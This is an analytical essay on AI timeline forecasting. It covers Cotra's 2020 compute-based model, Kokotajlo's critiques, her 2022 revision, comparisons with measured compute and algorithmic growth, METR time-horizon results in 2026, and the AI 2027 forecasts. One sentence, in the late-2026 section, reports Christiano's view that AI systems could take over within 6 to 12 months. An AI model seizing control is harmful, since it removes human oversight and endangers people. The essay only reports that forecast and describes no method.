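Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, praised Cotra's framework but thought 2050 was too late because she had put the likely computation requirement much too high. One listener recalled a 2022 talk in which he argued for ten-year timelines while saying that he stood on Cotra's shoulders. He later recalled that her model gave a median near 2030 when he used his preferred inputs.

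Kokotajlo made his best-known argument in a 2021 essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. He asked readers to imagine what researchers in 2020 could build if they suddenly had a trillion times more computation but understood AI no better. They might scale a language model up enormously, train a game-playing system on a vast library of games at once, or evolve artificial creatures in a simulated world. He thought it very likely that at least one such project would produce something transformative.

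GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that a trillion times more, or 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, would be enough. Unless they have a special reason to think that the true requirement lies near the top of the range, they have to put a good share of that 80% in the lower half, on requirements no more than a million times what GPT-3 used. Even on Cotra's assumptions, a millionfold increase wasn't far away. She expected that by 2030 a developer could afford about 23,000 times GPT-3's computation, and algorithms that double in efficiency every two years would multiply that by 32, for the equivalent of about 750,000 times as much.

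The calculation in the table below spreads the probability evenly over the twelve powers of ten, uses Cotra's trends for the medium-horizon anchor and leaves out her floor on the requirement.

| Chance that a trillion times more computation would have been enough in 2020 | Median year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2045 |
| 65% | 2038 |
| 80% | 2034 |
| 90% | 2032 |

On a rough reading of her weights, Cotra's own answer to Kokotajlo's question was a little over 50%. Raising it to 80% makes the median about a decade earlier, with no change to her forecasts of chips, budgets or algorithms. The argument is effective because it turns a dispute over genomes and horizons into a single question that a reader can at least try to answer.

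The answer is still an intuition about experiments that nobody could run. Yudkowsky, who also expected AI early, doubted that scaling up existing methods would work at all. The even spread can also be challenged. Cotra had reasons for putting less weight on the low end, including her market argument against very cheap transformative AI. But that argument weakens quickly as the compute requirement rises, and it gives little reason to doubt a requirement 100,000 times larger than anything anyone had tried.

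### Critics on the other side

Some critics thought Cotra's method made AI look too close. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* accepts that more inputs bring faster progress, but only if everything that progress requires is growing. It argues that AGI also needs deep conceptual work on what intelligence is, which has grown much less than computation. New researchers tend to think alike, many apply and vary existing ideas, and extra people can hardly speed up discoveries that have to come one after another.

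If that's correct, computation could become cheap on Cotra's schedule while researchers still lack a necessary idea. Her model allows for this only through its 10% chance that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little, and through the high requirements of some anchors. Other critics doubted that evolution set a dependable limit. Repeating its search requires a set of possible designs that includes a working one and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knew how to specify such a set.

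Another objection was that Cotra didn't try to model outside events, such as regulation, that might halt AI research. A commenter on her 2022 update, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, compared AI with nuclear power and human cloning, which governments regulate tightly. The commenter noted that regulation looks easier if AI progress depends on computation, since chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. If rules delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that left them out would look bad in hindsight. Another commenter doubted that voters and governments would react before it was too late. Leaving out such events is one of the clearest examples of a choice that made Cotra's dates earlier.

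These critics had less influence on the later debate than Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo. Their arguments rarely conclude with a specific year, which makes them harder to put into a spreadsheet but not weaker.

### Cotra moves to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra published a revised forecast, in which she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had given a 15% chance for 2036, the year Karnofsky had used in 2016.

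| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Cotra's year in 2020 | Cotra's year in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance:

1. She lowered the bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a model able to do nearly everything that a remote worker can do, especially in science. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If the field was ten years from a scientist-AI and AI systems made its research ten times faster, the wait would shrink to about one year.
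2. She thought such systems might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which had been her main reason for expecting long training horizons. A model that writes AI code can train on huge stores of existing code and get feedback quickly.
3. She gave explicit weight to a model trained much as GPT-3 was but scaled up to about the size of a brain. It would have a horizon of one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor.
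4. She allowed for money and AI itself to speed up research, instead of just extending past trends. Davidson was then working out this effect in detail.
5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale. She had expected that, so it counted for little.
6. On some benchmarks, AI had progressed notably faster than forecasters predicted.
7. A dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much useful computation as she had estimated.

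Cotra said that most of the change came from thinking and talking to people, and less from events. Her list is consistent with this, since none of the first four items is mainly about an event. She had not seen much evidence that AI systems could learn new skills more efficiently than she had assumed, but she had changed her view of whether they needed to.

Someone with the same information could have made most of these changes in 2020, so the original report's later forecast partly reflected arguments that Cotra hadn't yet taken far enough, which gives the charge of bias some support. But Open Philanthropy could hardly have been suppressing those arguments, since its own employee published them under her name a few months before ChatGPT was released. Cotra credited the researcher Carl Shulman with helping on the top two points and raising the fourth, and she thanked Kokotajlo for discussions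 of short-horizon training.

Her first item also makes the two medians harder to compare. Part of the ten-year shift comes from expecting transformation to begin with a less capable system, which partly changes what is being forecast. The shift also reflects a prediction that AI that could automate AI research would quickly lead to AI that could automate everything else. A reader who doubts that prediction could accept all of her evidence and stay closer to 2050. One commenter raised this objection, arguing that small tweaks to AI programs might be easy to automate without setting off an explosion of progress.

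### Reasons for later dates

Cotra found fewer reasons to move her forecast later than to move it earlier, and judged them a lot weaker. One came from Chinchilla, a 2022 result by DeepMind researchers about how much data a model of a given size should train on. Cotra had assumed that the data requirement rises more slowly than the number of parameters, but Chinchilla suggested that it should rise in proportion. One commenter put the best ratio at about 30 data points per parameter. For the model in Cotra's central case, that means about fourteen times as much data as her formula gives. At the growth rates in her medium-horizon anchor, this would move the forecast nearly three years later, about as much as the correction to computing prices moved it earlier.

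Readers questioned whether Chinchilla should lengthen timelines, since it was a discovery about how to train models more efficiently. It lengthens them only if a transformative model has to be about the size of a brain. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested dropping that assumption. An animal can't easily double its experience without doubling its lifespan, so brains may be bigger than they would be if data were easier to get, and a smaller model trained on more data might match them. The exchange illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint, because the same finding about neural networks points to later or earlier dates depending on how literally one takes the comparison with a brain.

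Cotra had also expected more companies to be selling useful products based on language models by then, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. She took their absence as a modest sign that the models were less capable than they seemed, or that turning capability into profit was harder than she had thought.

Some commenters disliked the shape of the new forecast. Cotra's numbers implied a chance of arrival of nearly 4% a year from 2036 to 2040, then 1% a year for a decade. They also put 10% on the few years before 2026 and only 5% on the four years after. Cotra agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit high. She defended some decline after 2040, arguing that developers could not keep increasing their spending so fast once a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars. She had warned that the numbers were volatile, and they are too imprecise for fine distinctions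 between neighbouring years.

Cotra's dates had moved toward Yudkowsky's, but she didn't adopt his reasons. She still rejected the idea that AI would suddenly become far more general when researchers stumbled on a deep core of intelligence. She put only about a 15% chance on anyone training transformative AI for less than $10 billion. Her new median came mostly from arguments that Shulman, Kokotajlo and Davidson had made within her own framework, so it's weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the framework was worthless.

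The revision made little difference to the budget. Cotra wrote that shorter timelines should in theory shift money toward AI from other areas such as biological risk, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it could, because it lacked the staff to find and evaluate grants. She expected the main change in her own behaviour to be sounding more urgent when recruiting people. Open Philanthropy had no obvious financial reason to want a new date in 2022, although urgency does help with recruiting.

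### Who was doing the criticising

The record of these arguments is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the too-early charge, that Open Philanthropy chose the earliest dates it could defend to make its work look urgent. Kokotajlo had shown how to get a median in the 2030s from Cotra's own model by changing inputs that were matters of judgement anyway. Open Philanthropy could have adopted his numbers in 2021 if it wanted to convey urgency. Instead, its leader said he leaned towards later dates, and critics spent two years telling Cotra, its best-known forecaster, that her dates were too late.

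Still, the critics were not a random sample. Cotra wrote that she constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very seldom that they were too short, "even though almost everyone in the world" would probably say they were too short, including economists and AI researchers. She admitted that she wasn't as curious about those people's objections as she perhaps should be. She had published the report on LessWrong, where many readers already worried about AI. An economist who didn't expect transformative AI before 2100 had little reason to read 169 pages about it and write a rebuttal.

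Some of the people who did respond had expected AI early for most of their lives. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his essay that in 1999, at nineteen, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for AI to surpass humans. He has since disowned the reasoning, and the mistake doesn't refute his later argument, but it does show that he came to Cotra's report from a community with a long-standing interest in near dates. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* complained that Yudkowsky had pushed back hard against 2050 but, as far as the commenter knew, only once against very short timelines. The commenter thought Cotra deserved some credit for resisting prominent people who expected AI within a few years.

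Critics who thought Cotra's dates were too early can also change their minds. *Updating my AI timelines* describes a substantial change in the views of its writer, whom others had come to see as "a long AI timelines guy". He now thought the barriers to human-level reasoning in language models were much weaker than he had believed. That is an ordinary reason to change one's mind, but each such change also left Cotra with fewer informed critics on that side.

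The criticism that 2050 was too late shows that Open Philanthropy was toward the later end among people who worried about AI, but not whether that group as a whole had judged the evidence correctly. If everyone in it had overestimated how close AI was, Cotra could have given the group's latest date and still have been too early. For the same reason, it is unclear whether her revision was a response to good arguments or, as some later readers suspected, to social pressure. She thought it might have left her near the median of the people she spent most time with.

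## The forecasts compared with what has happened since 2020

AI has improved faster than Cotra's or Davidson's model allowed for, mainly because algorithmic efficiency rose much faster than either forecaster assumed. In a February 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described the efficiency assumption as one bad estimate in an otherwise impressive model. He relied on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but Crox had to change more than one number to get an early date.

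### Forecast and measured growth

Alexander's comparison adds the length of training runs to the factors in both models, since a developer gets more computation from the same chips by running them for longer. The table shows yearly growth, so 3× means that a quantity triples every year. The measurements come from Epoch AI, and Cotra's numbers follow from the doubling times in her report.

| Quantity | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson's default settings | Measured |
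|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 4× until 2025, then 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.5× to 2.6× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | Slow growth | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Counted in the next row |
| Training computation | 5.3× until 2025, then 1.9× | About 2× | 3.6× to 4.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | About 7× until 2025, then at most 2.6× | 2.5× | 10.7× to 12× |

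Alexander thought both forecasters came close on spending and prices, and his assessment of Cotra is fair. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, cost about $400 million, so her forecast was, if anything, too high. Her price forecast was almost exactly right, though she had considered it the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken".

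Davidson's forecast has held up better, though its default settings had spending grow too slowly. The difference between annual growth of 1.9× and 2.6× compounds to a factor of about 5 over five years. The difference between 1.3× and 3× in algorithmic efficiency matters far more, because it compounds to a factor of about 65 over the same period.

In the retrospective, Alexander gives 3.6× both as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and as the measured growth in training computation alone. The measured figure is consistent with his total of 10.7, which is roughly 3.6 multiplied by the measured 3.0 for algorithms. The expected figure matches neither model. Crox put Davidson's figure at about 2.5×, and Cotra's starts well above 3.6× and then drops below it, averaging about 3.3× over the 20 years from 2020.

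### Why both models assumed slow algorithmic progress

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured for matching the image classifier AlexNet. She also had Paul Christiano's summary of a 2013 study of six other areas of computing, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She hadn't examined that study in detail because most of it predates the deep learning boom. She then lengthened these halving times to allow for the difference between a narrow test and a transformative model.

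At the measured rate, a tripling every year, the computation needed for a given result halves about every seven and a half months. Neither of Cotra's two sources contained a rate that fast. Had she used the 16-month figure unchanged, she would have assumed growth of 68% a year instead of about 30%, which would have removed a little under a third of the error (counted in powers of ten). The rest came from the evidence she had, and a forecaster with no stake in the answer, relying only on those two studies, would also have assumed a rate that was much too slow.

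Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. According to later research, the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on how hard the task is. Researchers had already found most of the savings available on an easy task like this, while the most advanced AI systems still had much room to improve.

Davidson's choice is harder to excuse, because by 2023 most of the measurements he knew of showed faster software progress than the rate he chose. To explain effective compute on Open Philanthropy's website, he suggested that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. This was only an illustration, but at the measured rate the figure would be about 240.

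Some critics think that Epoch AI overestimated the measured rate by mixing improvements to existing models with improvements that carry over to new and larger ones. Crox allowed for this in a pessimistic scenario with growth of only 50% a year, which would make Cotra's assumption only slightly too slow. Epoch AI may also have underestimated the rate, because some inventions, such as the transformer, help large models more than small ones, and tests on small models would miss part of the gain.

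### From growth rates to dates

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model as about 12 powers of ten in effective compute. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, crossing that distance takes

12 / log₁₀(g) years.

Starting from 2020, this would take about 22 years at 3.6× a year, until 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7× a year, until 2032.

Cotra's actual median was about ten years later than 2042 because growth in her model slows as spending nears its cap and the computation requirement reaches its floor. Davidson's model has a similar slowdown. The largest training run can use at most 10% of the world's AI chips, and with his default settings it reaches that limit around 2029. After that, training computation grows by only about 25% a year until AI itself starts to speed up the growth.

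The floor on the compute requirement counts against Alexander's claim that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. In the worked example for her medium-horizon anchor, tripling algorithmic efficiency every year makes the requirement reach the floor sooner, in 2026, but the date stays at 2045.

Removing the floor as well brings the date forward to about 2033. Algorithms would by then have to be more than a million times as efficient as in 2020, but Cotra allowed for only a thousandfold improvement. If the measured rate has held since 2020, algorithms have already improved about a thousandfold. Her estimate of how far they could improve may therefore turn out to be as mistaken as her estimate of how fast, but this isn't settled.

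### Crox made two corrections

Alexander wrote that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers. But in Crox's own results, Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date only to late 2034, and the rest of the change came from a much lower estimate of the computation needed for full automation.

| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's defaults | 2040 |
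| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower computation requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox gave "around 2030" as the overall answer after considering slower and faster scenarios too.

Crox lowered the requirement by starting from what AI could already do. The best systems of late 2024 had taken roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train, and Crox guessed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six powers of ten more effective FLOP. Starting from 2.5% takes a little over five, which puts full automation at about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of Davidson's 10³⁶.

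The 2.5% figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Crox cited a 2024 test where AI systems did as well on research engineering problems as people who had about four hours, but no such test measures a share of all research work. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. The optimistic scenario used 10% and had AI doing every task by the end of 2026, a forecast that has almost certainly failed. The pessimistic scenario used 1% and much slower growth, and reached full automation around 2036.

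Getting to 2030 therefore took both a newer measurement of algorithms and a new guess about the requirement. That new guess wasn't possible in 2020, because no AI system could yet do a meaningful share of research.

### Was the method sound?

Alexander still thinks the report was mostly right. More computation did keep producing better AI, as Cotra had assumed and many of her critics had doubted. The stranger anchors had little effect on the forecast, since the median barely changes if one keeps only the medium-horizon anchor. He also gives Yudkowsky credit for the direction of his criticism. Yudkowsky had argued in effect that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody invented something better, and so far deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly.

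Critics of the retrospective didn't find it reassuring that the extreme anchors cancel out. Nobody would put much trust in an economist whose growth forecast looked sensible only because one absurd possibility balanced another. They also disputed the claim that no new paradigm had appeared. In 2024 developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4, so some of the progress must have come from elsewhere. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, clearly accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared.

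Alexander considers this shift too small to matter when the gap is 12 powers of ten. He is probably right that it does not explain Cotra's error, but the shift shows that training computation is an incomplete measure of progress. Davidson had partly anticipated this by allowing a model to run longer on each problem.

The more serious objection is that the framework can produce almost any date. Kokotajlo got a median near 2030, in 2022 Alexander got 2065, and Crox's scenarios ran from 2026 to about 2036, all using inputs they could defend. The match between Crox's version and what many people now expect is therefore weak evidence for the method, especially since Crox knew in 2025 which dates people found plausible.

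The versions that gave early dates had also dropped most of the biology. Kokotajlo used his own judgement of how much computation AGI would need, and Crox worked backwards from existing AI systems. Still, Crox's requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP falls between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, which together had half the weight. Her anchors covered a plausible range, but it was far too wide to narrow AGI's arrival to a single decade.

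Despite the wide range of its anchors, Cotra's model gave too little probability to early dates, with less than a 10% chance for dates as early as the present median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified the reason before the retrospective appeared. The model used single fixed numbers for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, although both were uncertain and could change over time. If Cotra had used ranges for both rates as wide as those for her anchors, the model would have given early dates more probability.

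### An economic transformation is a different event

Another defense of Cotra's 2020 report is that its main prediction hasn't failed. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. No such growth has begun, so her median forecast of about 2050 could still prove accurate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the date when an AI system has a given ability from the date when it changes the physical world, and from the date when people can no longer alter the outcome. Cotra (2026) made a related point in *Six milestones for AI automation*, where she warned that if powerful AI is only a few years away, a different definition can double or triple the median forecast. One of her definitions of full automation requires that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She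 contrasted this with a much lower standard, which machines meet as soon as they can make any progress at all without people.

People who expect a slow transformation can extrapolate AI's economic effects instead of its test scores. One such forecast put the automation of all remote work about 20 years away. Factories, regulation and the difficulty of reorganising companies could hold growth back.

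Still, the definition doesn't make the inputs accurate. Cotra's model estimated when someone could afford the necessary computation, and faster algorithms make that date earlier under any definition. If AI takes over AI research before 2030, her 2050 median would be accurate only if another two decades passed before economic growth accelerated sharply, a delay her model didn't include.

### AI in late 2026

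METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the time horizon had doubled every four months on METR's original set of software tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

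The results are worse for work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, so a long time horizon in programming doesn't mean that AI can run a research programme.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied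 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR and Cotra use "horizon" to mean different things. METR's is the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's is how long a model must act during training before it gets feedback. Alexander treats the two as comparable when he says that existing AI has ruled out Cotra's shortest anchor. But a model that trained mostly with feedback after short intervals and then completed day-long tasks would support her short-horizon anchor.

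Cotra, who now works at METR, has continued to publish forecasts. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She treated the 12-hour figure as imprecise because its 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. But the same model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

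There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, the effect Davidson added to Cotra's model. METR investigated this inside Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

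METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that guess to calculate that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Davidson's formula for partial automation, a 1.7-fold speed-up of research would mean that AI does very roughly 16% to 41% of research tasks. The true share may be higher because progress also depends on chips. With Davidson's default settings, AI would first be able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks in 2036, while Crox's update put that date at 2026. Research is only one kind of cognitive work, but the evidence so far favours Crox's date.

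Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now all think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%, so their forecasts are also volatile. One of the simple models they used, a newer one by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep accelerating.

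Other forecasters are a little more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, whose discussions with Cotra helped start her 2020 report, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Most of these forecasts rely heavily on the same METR assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

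### Verdicts that have to wait

Open Philanthropy's models assumed too little growth in effective compute, but it is too early to tell whether their dates were too late. Cotra's 2020 model gave about an 8% chance that the computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030. Suppose a rival forecast had given a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by then, and treat affordability and arrival as equivalent. Arrival by 2030 would be strong evidence against Cotra's model, favouring the rival by about 6 to 1, whereas non-arrival would be only weak evidence for her model, favouring it by less than 2 to 1.

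The forecasts for 2027 will be tested much sooner. If AI research still needs people in 2028, the most likely explanation will be that progress on checkable tasks didn't carry over to tasks that need judgement, and the long training horizons that Cotra once worried about will look more relevant again. Nobody yet knows whether algorithms will keep improving far beyond her thousandfold limit.

AI has so far advanced faster than Open Philanthropy's models predicted, and Cotra has revised towards earlier dates, which fits the charge that the original dates were too late. But many people who didn't work for such a funder made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, superforecasters and the general public had all expected too little, as had Todd. Only the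 leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

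## Whether other forecasters followed the funder's numbers

That so many people underestimated AI progress helps answer the charge against Open Philanthropy only if they reached their dates independently. A dominant funder could have changed how people reason about timelines, by giving them a model to work with, and could also have changed which year they name. There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced people's reasoning. The evidence that it influenced their dates is mixed and depends on whose forecasts one looks at.

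### The method spread further than the date

Cotra's draft is over 200 pages with appendices, so most people who used it probably knew it from summaries. Epoch AI, which published a summary in 2022, thought the report had likely been a major influence on the views of many AI safety researchers. It also reported anecdotally that people working on AI governance were already using the results.

Karnofsky brought the forecasts to a wider audience in 2021 with his "Most Important Century" essays, which argue that AI could make this century the most important in history. *AI Timelines* presents Cotra's report alongside a survey of AI researchers, Davidson's prior and the two studies of economic growth. Karnofsky told readers that many of these reports came from Open Philanthropy and that he was its co-chief executive. He estimated a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two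 in three by 2100. A reader who took the 50% date from his account would have got 2060, ten years later than Cotra's median.

Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He hoped that if the ideas gained broader credibility, more people would bother to criticise them. He and his colleagues had commissioned outside reviews, from machine learning researchers for Cotra's report and from economists for Davidson's report on growth. The reviews were a sensible precaution, but they meant that the organisation that had supplied the main arguments and the popular summary had also commissioned some of the criticism.

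Later modellers kept the structure of Cotra's model and dropped most of the biology. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Epoch AI's Direct Approach resembles Cotra's model but uses more recent data and estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training computation and its performance. With its default inputs, it gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. Epoch AI's staff did not offer this as their considered view, since the defaults only extend past trends. Still, the median is 14 years earlier than Cotra's, even though the two models have the same structure. GATE, Epoch AI's later economic model, also measures the distance to full automation in effective compute.

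### Whether the "AI 2027" team built on Cotra

The best-known forecasts of recent years come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its leader, Kokotajlo, has said that his work builds on Cotra's. Before ChatGPT, he compared her framework to the models scientists use to forecast warming, and argued that everyone's timelines should be variations on it.

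A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought Kokotajlo's models were obviously not based on Cotra's and found it weird that he credited her. Another asked why, if the same method could produce a forecast of either 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that he started with an intuition and chose the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that playing with Cotra's model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to say how much, and that intuition still played a central role in his forecasts.

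Both sides can cite the AI Futures Project's 2026 model, which forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra's model, it sets a requirement in effective compute and calculates when developers will reach it. It also includes Davidson's addition, an allowance for AI's help with research along the way.

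However, the requirement no longer has anything to do with brains. The forecasters work it out in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift, and they also offer a simple version that needs no estimate of computation at all. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

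log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

This gives similar results to the full model, which suggests that the group could have reached roughly its present date without Cotra's framework, even if other parts of the model draw on her work. The forecasters have also begun to doubt the framework's central quantity, writing that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

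Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the methods share a model of how effective compute grows, and the same people guessed the inputs. Agreement among Cotra's anchors was less impressive than it sounded for much the same reason. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

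The commenter therefore seems right about the evidence behind the dates, and Kokotajlo seems right about the structure of the model. Kokotajlo says that Cotra's work also helped move him toward a date twenty years earlier than hers. Critics who say that the funder's forecast held everyone to later dates hardly have that kind of influence in mind.

### Eight medians from Oxford

Forecasts made before Cotra's report help show whether people copied Open Philanthropy's dates. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on long-term risks, to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each year. They did not see one another's curves, and Ord did not include the institute's director, Nick Bostrom. Ord gave the results in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* in December 2025. The eight medians were 2024,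 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

The median of these forecasts is 2034, and removing any one person's would not change it. Six of the eight forecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2035, when Open Philanthropy's only published figure was Karnofsky's "at least 10%" by 2036. These forecasters had clearly not adopted a cautious date to match the funder's.

The eight people's numbers are limited evidence, partly because Ord may have caught the group at an unusually anxious moment. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading AI safety researchers were arguing that AGI was five years away and DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had frightened people. Ord also published the numbers only after they had begun to look good, though there is no sign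 that he left out any that looked bad.

MacAskill recalled that many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. His impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. If he is right, it would be odd to describe those people as followers of her 2050 date.

### Researchers, Metaculus and the 2022 tournament

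AI researchers gave later dates than the Oxford group. As Karnofsky read the survey he used in 2021, they gave human-level machine intelligence about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. Cotra's 2020 forecast is close to this, with a somewhat lower chance for 2036 and an earlier median. But a minority of respondents were asked slightly different questions and gave much later dates. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a reanalysis of such surveys, finds that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Cotra's forecast can therefore look either typical of researchers or early, depending on which question they were asked.

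Metaculus's median of 2052 matches the one from Cotra's model and may simply reflect her report. A commenter in the 2025 thread also thought that people who worry about AI risk or work in AI are overrepresented among Metaculus users. That would help explain why Metaculus users forecast AI better than most people, but it would also make them a poor check on a funder from the same circles.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included forecasters further removed from Open Philanthropy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Forecasters worked in teams and exchanged arguments. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

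Hadshar reports that in a survey at the end, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that brings a comparably profound transformation. The median was only 3.75% for "transformative AI", which the question defined as AI that makes world output in some year exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. That threshold is lower than the 20% to 30% annual growth Cotra had in mind, so the superforecasters disagreed with her even more than one would infer from the percentages alone.

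| Forecasters | Number | Event | Probability or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford staff, 2017 | 8 | AGI | Median 2034 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1 | Transformative AI | Median 2050 |
| AI researchers, as read by Karnofsky in 2021 | – | Human-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2060 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Up to 89 | World output up more than 15% in a year | 16% by 2070 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Up to 80 | World output up more than 15% in a year | 3.75% by 2070 |

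Small differences in these numbers mean little. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100. The second figure can't consistently be lower than the first, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts were even less consistent, at 16% and 10%. Most of them also worked on other subjects, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and too few AI specialists answered the questions related to Cotra's model for their answers to be analysed separately.

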